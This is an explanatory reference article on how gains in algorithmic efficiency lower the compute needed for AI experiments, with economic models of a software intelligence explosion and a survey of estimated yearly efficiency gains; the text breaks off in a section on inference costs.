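# How algorithmic efficiency gains loosen the compute limit on AI experiments

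## What AI experiments are and how much compute they use

Developers of large AI models make progress mainly by experiment. A researcher has an idea, such as a new source of training text or a change to the model's internal design, trains a model with it, and measures whether the result is better. Each test occupies specialised chips for hours, days or weeks, so the supply of computing power, or compute, limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. Many discoveries in AI research are ways to get the same result from less compute, and some of these also reduce the compute that later experiments need. The strength of this feedback matters for forecasts of AI progress, because developers are handing more of the research to AI systems, and copies of an AI system can multiply faster than chip factories can expand.

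"Experiment compute" here means the computing power a developer uses to test research ideas. It excludes the final training of a released model and serving customers.

### Training runs and their cost

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training run sets those values. The model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. The training program measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

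Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. A widely used rule puts the total at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, which adds four. The rule leaves out some of the computation needed for long texts. For designs that activate only part of the model on each token, only the active parameters count.

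A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the useful work a chip does in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. That work is the chip's peak speed times its hardware utilization, the share of the peak used for the model's necessary calculations. Their chip has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 25% utilization and a rent of $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, training the small model takes about 135 chip-hours and costs about $270.

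Commercial models are far larger. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 80,000 to 400,000 times the compute of the small example. No laboratory can routinely test ideas at that size, so researchers test them on small models and use scaling laws to infer what would happen on large ones.

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to the compute behind it. Suppose a laboratory has fitted this one (the numbers are invented):

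loss = 1.7 + (compute ÷ 10²⁰)^−0.15

The predicted loss is 2.7 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 2.2 at 10²² FLOP and about 1.95 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and 1.7, a floor that no amount of compute can get below. These predictions assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the sizes anyone has measured, which is a substantial assumption when the target run is thousands of times larger than the tests.

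### Kinds of experiment

The simplest experiment compares a small training run that includes one change with an otherwise identical run without it. Each experiment costs a few hundred dollars, so a laboratory can afford thousands of them.

A related design, called an ablation, starts from a complete training recipe and removes one component at a time. For a recipe with ten components, this takes eleven runs, one with the full recipe and ten that each leave out one component. Results also vary by chance because the parameters start from random values, and a useful change may shift the loss by less than this variation. Doing each run three times to account for this brings the total to 33 runs, which would cost nearly $9,000 for the small model above.

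Neither design shows whether a gain will hold at a larger size. To estimate that, researchers run a scaling series, in which they train the same method at several sizes and fit a curve to the results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared an older and a newer type of network in runs of 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, then projected the difference out to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay on software progress, is sceptical of an extrapolation that long. Adding larger runs would shorten the extrapolation, but they would use most of the compute. In a series of five runs, each using ten times as much compute as the one before, the largest uses 90% of the total.

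In a reinforcement-learning trial, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, and a checking program or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A trial may need a great many complete attempts, called rollouts, to show whether a new scoring method or set of tasks is useful. Much of the compute goes into generating rollouts, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does, so Denain and Wu assume a lower hardware utilization for this kind of work.

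In an evaluation, researchers give a finished or partly trained model a set of test tasks and score the answers. The model only produces text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. A test of 1,000 questions with 10,000 tokens of output for each would take a 100-billion-parameter model about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a sixtieth of the small training run. Evaluations of that size use little compute, but a laboratory repeats them on every candidate model, and the answers can be much longer.

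Research also uses compute for work that is not quite experimentation, such as generating and filtering training data or running AI coding agents for a company's own staff. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes verified public accounts of how AI companies use their chips, includes these uses in research compute. It has a separate category for idle chips, such as spares and newly delivered racks.

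### Software progress and effective compute

Some of the ideas that pass these tests contribute to software progress, which is improvement in algorithms, data and code that lets the same hardware reach a higher capability, or the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's essay gives the examples of filtering training data and moving to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Many writers call this "algorithmic progress", which the essay describes as a poor name because much of the gain may come from better data.

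Researchers usually measure software progress by comparing two scaling curves. Under the invented law above, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes 10²² FLOP. If a new method reaches the same loss with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, the efficiency gain is a factor of two. A laboratory that adopts the method and still uses 10²² FLOP gets a loss of about 2.15. The old method would have needed 2 × 10²² FLOP for that, so for training models, the new method has the same effect as doubling the laboratory's chips.

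Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen reference date. Gains from independent improvements multiply. If one method halves the compute needed for a given result and a second cuts the remaining requirement to a third, 10²² FLOP of physical compute amounts to 6 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute.

This number assumes that the gain is equal at every size of training run, which is often untrue, according to Epoch AI's essay. It also measures how much compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, not how many useful experiments a given set of chips can run. A laboratory whose effective compute has doubled can train the old model twice with the compute that one run used to need, but it may not learn twice as much if experiments on that model are no longer worth doing.

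Better code can also save chip time without reducing the number of FLOP in a run. Raising hardware utilization from 25% to 50%, for example, halves the chip-hours. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, this is worth as much as a method that halves the FLOP.

### How developers divide their compute

Published figures for a model's "training compute" normally cover only the final run that produced the released model, so they can mislead readers about how much compute its development used. In an article on GPT-5, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI used less compute for that model's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its development as a whole, including experiments.

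The most detailed breakdown of a leading developer's compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, which is running finished models for users. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to final training runs. Of the $6.8 billion total, roughly a quarter went to serving users, 7% to training the released models, and two thirds to all other research and development.

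These numbers are rough, partly because the investor documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents also spread research compute over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess that this meant two. The inference figure presumably omits what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so if that spending is counted, the share of compute that served users was higher than a quarter.

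Denain and Wu later made the same comparison for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

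MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. The low share for final runs is more likely to be general because it appears at companies of such different sizes, although three companies are a small sample.

The remainder is an upper limit on experiment compute, since it also includes compute used for synthetic data and for models that the companies trained but never released. The shares also measure spending. Experiments' share of the operations performed would be smaller, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do. Denain and Wu attribute this waste to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

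Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published more recent figures on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three measures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose this measure partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify. In one week in July, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Counting only the research work that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these low estimates because it did not count work that advances both safety and capability as safety research.

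That division, between safety and other research, is different from the one between experiments and final runs. The figures also cover only a week, and the mix could be quite different during a large training run. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is more useful for comparing research with serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and, by estimate, less than a third for serving customers. The split is similar to OpenAI's in 2024. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's compute budget is growing fourfold annually.

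The number of experiments such sums buy depends almost entirely on the size of each experiment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If they did nothing else, those chips could complete about 300,000 of the $270 training runs every day. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2024 spending assumes that GPT-4.5's final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. An experiment at 1% of that scale would take roughly 0.9 to 4 million chip-hours, so all of OpenAI's chips together could complete only 10 to 47 such experiments a day.

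### The objection from compute

This scarcity underlies a common objection to the idea that AI systems could speed up AI research without limit. Automation supplies more researchers, or faster ones, but they still have to test their ideas on the same chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running on it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed in this model, ten times the research labour yields only about 3.5 times the pace, and a hundred times the labour about 13 times. Others think compute limits progress more strictly than this. Tom's Hardware, writing about Anthropic's warning on self-improving AI, called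 compute capacity the binding constraint and cited sold-out memory chips and waits of three to seven years for power grid connections.

The researcher Tom Davidson has developed the reply that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year.

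## The feedback loop from cheaper experiments to faster research

Davidson makes this reply in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through software alone, with the stock of hardware fixed. Davidson considers the shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea, and he restates it in the form economists use before answering it.

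### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists often describe production with a formula that combines two inputs. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, all measured so that today's value is 1. The weight α sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. ρ describes how easily one input can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the product K^α × L^(1−α), which is the form of Greenblatt's model. Below zero the inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

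If ρ is negative, the pace of progress has a ceiling. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the second term disappears, so with K still at 1, the pace approaches α^(1/ρ). For α = 0.5, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, at ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times, at ρ = −0.4. The table gives the pace that the formula predicts for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed.

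| Research labour (today = 1) | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing, which Epoch AI cited to argue that a software-driven acceleration would end early. Davidson reports that other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, implying ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise production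 around whichever input has become plentiful.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This guess rests mainly on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviews with AI researchers produced a range of 2 to 20 times today's pace if cognitive labour became abundant, with experiment compute as a likely bottleneck. That range does little to narrow ρ, because its lower part fits under either ceiling.

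Davidson argues that the exact value of ρ within his preferred range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But it appears to matter sooner, since in the table the pace at ρ = −0.2 is only a third of the pace at ρ = 0 when labour is a thousand times today's level.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

All these ceilings assume that K stays at 1. Davidson replies that the scarce input is the number of experiments, which doubles at a fixed capability when software becomes twice as efficient. The same gain also lets a laboratory run more copies of its AI researchers. Both inputs in the formula therefore grow, contrary to the objection's premise that one of them is fixed.

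Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If better algorithms made it possible to train a system of that size on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. They add that further progress may require more experiments, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. This would outweigh the savings only if the number of experiments required rose faster than the compute needed for each one fell.

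*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* applies the point to an imagined company whose research is already automated. By then, earlier algorithmic progress has meant that experiments on fairly capable models need much less compute, so automated research starts from a better position. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much further the compute needed for experiments falls.

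The argument changes the predictions of economic models of AI research. In the baseline model of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, but research compute stays fixed. If the two inputs are complements, explosive growth requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. In an online discussion, Whitfill agreed that efficiency gains could raise both inputs if the algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for AI labour also reduces the compute needed for experiments.

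With that change, Y has no fixed ceiling if the number of experiments grows as fast as the supply of labour, even when the inputs are strong complements. This is because doubling both K and L in the formula doubles Y, whatever the value of ρ.

The correction also affects the evidence on how easily labour and compute replace each other. Whitfill and Wu compared compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 from the size of that response. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), and values above 1 indicate substitutes while values below 1 indicate complements.

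If software also made experiments cheaper, their price fell faster than the price of compute, and the laboratories appear to have responded less strongly to falling prices. Whitfill assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months and got a revised elasticity of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside Davidson's range and hard to distinguish from zero. The estimate is fragile because it rests on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and because Whitfill and Wu, lacking data, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Their alternative version, which counts only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, gave an elasticity near zero.

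### A simple model of the loop

The model below is an illustration made for this reference. It shows how strong the feedback from experiments that need less compute must be for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. It assumes that AI systems do all the research and that the split of chips between running those systems and running experiments stays constant.

Let A be the level of software, meaning its efficiency relative to today. The model has four relations:

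- L ∝ A. A fixed set of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to software efficiency.
- N ∝ A^θ. N is the number of useful experiments the chips can run, and θ is the pass-through: the percentage rise in N when software efficiency rises by 1%.
- R = L^a × N^b, with a + b = 1. R is research output. Doubling both labour and experiments doubles it.
- growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β). Progress is faster when there is more research and slower when software is already advanced.

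The last relation is standard in growth economics, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. Epoch AI applied it to software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

Substituting the first two relations into the third gives

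R ∝ A^a × A^(bθ) = A^(a + bθ)

and putting this into the growth relation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ(a + bθ) − β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if the exponent is positive, so if λ(a + bθ) is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for acceleration:

r(a + bθ) > 1, where r = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Eth and Davidson work out its effect in a simpler model, where research output is proportional to the software level, which is equivalent to θ = 1 here. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 35% longer than the one before if r = 0.7, and 37% less time if r = 3.

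*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the condition. It adds up the strengths of all the paths by which the level of software affects the rate at which software improves. Progress accelerates if a 1% higher level raises the absolute rate of improvement by more than 1%. The model treats experiment compute as a fixed input that better software does not increase. The term bθ in the condition above adds the path from better software to more experiment compute.

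### How much pass-through the loop needs

Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 and 0.45, come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay on Anthropic's productivity claims for its Mythos model. He also considers 0.7 and 0.3 plausible, or 0.3 and 0.7. With software held constant, the number of experiments is proportional to compute, so we can use the same exponents as a and b. The next table shows the value r must exceed for progress to accelerate and how much research output changes each time software efficiency doubles.

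| Pass-through θ | Research output when A doubles (a = 0.55) | Required r (a = 0.55, b = 0.45) | Required r (a = 0.7, b = 0.3) | Required r (a = 0.3, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | × 1.71 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 0 | × 1.46 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| −0.5 | × 1.25 | 3.08 | 1.82 | None is enough |

At full pass-through, the requirement is 1 whatever the exponents are, because a and b add up to 1. The exponents matter more as pass-through falls. If research depends mostly on experiments, as in the last column, a pass-through of −0.5 makes acceleration impossible, because each improvement in software reduces research output.

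Suppose r is 1.5 (an invented value; estimates vary widely), with λ = 1 and β = 2/3. When software efficiency doubles, further progress becomes harder, and keeping the same growth rate takes 1.59 times as much research. At θ = 1, research output doubles, so growth becomes about 26% faster. At θ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.71 and growth becomes about 8% faster. At θ = 0, output rises by a factor of only 1.46, and growth slows by about 8%. In this example, whether the loop accelerates depends on how much the efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for experiments.

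Greenblatt describes the exponents as guesses and expects them to hold only for changes smaller than about thirtyfold. His labour term measures how much faster the existing staff work, whereas the model's L counts additional AI researchers working in parallel, which he considers much less useful than the same multiple in speed. An exponent of 0.55 is therefore probably too high for a laboratory that uses its software gains only to run more copies. But the model also leaves out improvements in the quality of AI researchers, which would make effective labour grow faster than their number.

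### When labour cannot replace experiments

In the product form R = L^a × N^b, more labour always increases research output, even if the number of experiments stays the same. The strict alternative assumes that every piece of research needs labour and experiments in a fixed proportion, so output depends only on whichever input is scarcer.

With θ below 1, automated labour grows faster than the number of experiments and eventually becomes abundant. From then on, R ∝ N ∝ A^θ, and the growth relation becomes

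growth rate of A ∝ A^(λθ − β)

so progress accelerates only if rθ is greater than 1. This is a much harder condition to meet. At θ = 0.5 the required r is 2, compared with 1.29 under Greenblatt's exponents. At θ = 0 or below, no value of r is enough. Only at θ = 1 is the requirement still 1.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly for simplicity. The paper notes that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, because labour does not limit progress in the model. The conclusion also depends on measuring the input in compute. If the input were the number of experiments, progress could accelerate on fixed hardware whenever rθ exceeded 1, even if additional labour contributed nothing.

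Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similar result about two other requirements: how quickly AI becomes able to perform more kinds of research task, and how quickly the AI labour from a given amount of compute grows. Research tasks are complements in this model, so the slower of the two determines whether acceleration lasts. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute. If experiments and labour are also complements, lasting acceleration also requires rθ > 1.

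Most views lie between the product form and strict complements, with a moderately negative ρ, which means the loop can accelerate for a time and then slow down. With ρ = −0.2, θ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, labour and experiments matter equally at the start, so the relevant figure is 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.13, and progress accelerates. As labour becomes plentiful, extra labour contributes less, and the figure falls towards 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts", and warn that meeting the condition once does not guarantee meeting it later.

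The same example shows why running more experiments raises Davidson's ceiling on research output but may not sustain acceleration. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited labour can raise research output to 32 times today's level. If software then becomes ten times as efficient and θ is 0.5, the same chips can run 3.2 times as many experiments, and the ceiling rises to about 100 times today's level. But progress has also become harder, so maintaining the same growth rate takes 4.6 times as much research. The maximum pace of progress therefore falls from 32 times today's to about 22. After a hundredfold improvement in software, it is about 15.

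At θ = 1, the maximum pace rises instead, to about 69 times today's pace after a tenfold improvement and 150 times after a hundredfold one. At θ = 0, it falls to 7 times today's pace and then 1.5 times. Partial pass-through can thus raise the maximum pace substantially even when it is too weak to make research accelerate. After the hundredfold improvement, the maximum pace at θ = 0.5 is still ten times the maximum without any pass-through.

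### What makes the pass-through high or low

Two quantities determine θ: how far a software gain reduces the compute needed for a given kind of experiment, and how much more demanding experiments must become to remain useful as software improves. If a 1% gain in software allows e% more experiments of the same kind, but a useful experiment also has to become s% larger, then θ is approximately e − s.

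Full pass-through, θ = 1, means that the compute needed per experiment falls by the full efficiency gain, and experiments do not have to grow. For example, a laboratory might test ways of filtering training data on models of a fixed capability. If better methods halve the compute needed to train such a model, and the results remain as informative, the laboratory can run twice as many useful tests with the same compute. The gain has to hold at the test model's size and apply to the kind of computation the test uses. Faster text generation does little for an experiment that is almost entirely training.

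Pass-through is lower when only part of an experiment becomes more efficient. Suppose that training and evaluation each use half of an experiment's compute, and a new method halves the compute needed for training but leaves evaluation unchanged. The whole experiment then needs 75% as much compute as before, so the same chips can run a third more experiments, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.4. Each further halving of training compute helps less. Even if training needed only a hundredth of its original compute, the chips could run only about twice as many experiments as at the start, because evaluation would use nearly all of the compute. θ can therefore fall over time, although the simple model treats it as constant. Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show how progress on one part of AI development can stall when another part does not improve.

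Pass-through can be zero for different reasons. New methods might save compute only in very large training runs, so that small experiments need as much as before. Or experiments at a given capability might need less compute, but researchers might have to test ever more capable models to learn anything new. If useful experiments must always use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of them, however good the software becomes. This is the main reply to Davidson's argument.

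Pass-through is negative if the effective compute needed for a useful experiment grows faster than software efficiency. At θ = −0.5, a laboratory can run 29% fewer useful experiments each time software efficiency doubles. This would happen if, with each doubling, a useful experiment needed 2.8 times as much effective compute, so that it occupied the chips for 1.4 times as long even with the better software. More capable models could have this effect if researchers could learn about them only by setting longer tasks and running more attempts.

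Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers might also learn more from each experiment by catching bugs before a run begins, choosing more informative tests and stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. These savings may be large, but they come from additional labour. The exponent a already includes the benefit of labour, so adding the savings to θ as well would count them twice.

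## How fast training and inference have become cheaper

The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how fast software efficiency improves. In simulations by Tadepalli, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

Researchers usually express the rate of algorithmic progress as a factor per year. At 3 times a year, reaching a given capability takes a third of the training compute it took a year earlier. Because these gains compound, three years of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 27 at 3 times a year, and by a factor of 1,000 at 10 times a year. Published central estimates range from about 2.5 to about 60 times a year.

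The standard figure of a threefold efficiency gain per year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. It also predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Later studies have used two methods and mostly found faster progress.

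### Tracking the least compute that reaches a score

The more direct method picks a benchmark score and tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses this method with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index that averages ten common benchmarks. For each score level, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than every earlier model that did, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the annual rate at which the required compute falls.

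The rates for 2023 to 2025 differ enormously between score levels. The rate is 17-fold a year at an index score of 30, 30,000-fold at 45, and 2-fold at 50. The 30,000-fold rate is based on six models released within seven months. The fitted line falls about 300-fold over those months, and the method extends that pace to a full year.

Scher's median rate across the score levels is a factor of 16 a year, and his average using subjective weights is 57, which the title rounds to 60. Leaving out the score level of 45 would cut the weighted average to about 25, so the median is the safer summary. After also considering other studies, Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

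A critic commenting on Scher's post suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were responsible for the high rates. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the objection.

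This method measures what Scher calls catch-up progress: how quickly developers can repeat, with less compute, what a model has already achieved. Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, among the most capable models of the time, because later developers know the result is possible and can train on the earlier model's outputs. Catch-up is probably also the more relevant kind of progress for experiments, since a laboratory that tests ideas on models of fixed, modest capability is repeating something already achieved.

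### Fitting capability, compute and date together

The other method fits an equation to many models at once. It needs a measure of capability that works over several years, and single benchmarks rarely do, because models soon reach the top scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a common scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 overlapping benchmarks. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

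C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k is difficult because newer models tend to have both more training compute and better software, and a simple comparison cannot separate the two effects. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ho and Denain's team therefore measured k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Llama. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a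 year.

Because k is in the exponent, modest differences in it change the estimated rate a lot. Using only Llama 2, where k is 0.20, gives a rate of 4× per year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20×. The same team also tried an ordinary regression on compute and date, which gave 20×, and the fixed-score method, which gave a median of 10× and individual results from 2× to 400×. The team trusts these alternatives less than its main estimate, but the choice of technique alone evidently changes the answer by a factor of three or more.

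*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The paper uses the slope to estimate how much of the historical growth in time horizons came from compute and attributes the rest to software, which gives a software efficiency gain of about 3.5 times a year. The Qwen time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, so the result is not fully independent of the other estimates.

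Two figures from 2026 for yearly efficiency gains combine earlier evidence. In February, in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Ho gave a rough best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training. In October, Tadepalli pooled four estimates, with half the weight on inference, and got 2.5 times a year.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Times per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Performance at predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
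| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Capability on the common scale | 6 | 1–50 across model families |
| Same study, regression on compute and date | Capability on the common scale | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| Same study, least compute | Capability on the common scale | 10 | 2–400 across capability levels |
| Scher, 2025 | Score on a benchmark index | 20 (median of data: 16) | 2–200 (80%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | METR time horizon | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
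| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Overall judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Pool of training and inference estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

With updated data, the interval for the 2024 study widens to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The evidence supports a rate of several times a year but not a precise figure. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's essay converts that improvement into a similar rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

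### Why the estimates are so uncertain

A trend line fitted to only two or three models can have almost any slope. For example, xAI released Grok 4 about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that gap as a trend would imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

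Leading companies rarely disclose their training compute, and the missing data can distort the rates. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's score level first and plausibly used less compute, but Scher left it out for lack of a good compute estimate. The line for that level therefore starts at Grok 3 and slopes down more steeply than it would with o1 included.

The statistical model in one of Ho's papers also assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date, but in fact they differ. If the early data come mostly from weaker laboratories and the later data from stronger ones, the estimated rate of progress will be too high, because it includes the difference between laboratories. The reverse pattern would make the estimate too low. Whitfill has argued that correcting the assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value,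 which Ho considers a potentially devastating objection.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, on a scale where the most capable models gain about 0.55 units a year. Random groupings of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. Tuning therefore does not seem to explain most of the measured progress, although a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect.

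The lack of data on post-training could make the estimates too low. Post-training is everything after the initial text prediction, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, and companies publish little about how much compute it uses. Epoch AI's essay lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. Most annual rates include only part of such gains. However, reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, which offsets some of the compute they save in training.

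### The falling cost of inference

Inference efficiency has to be measured separately because a method that makes models cheaper to train may not make them cheaper to run. It affects the cost of running AI researchers, rollouts and evaluations.

The evidence comes mainly from prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a roughly fourfold drop each year. Some of that decline comes from better chips and stronger competition. The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a task, since a reasoning model may need many more tokens to finish it.

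Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for these problems. They calculated the cost of a complete benchmark test by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

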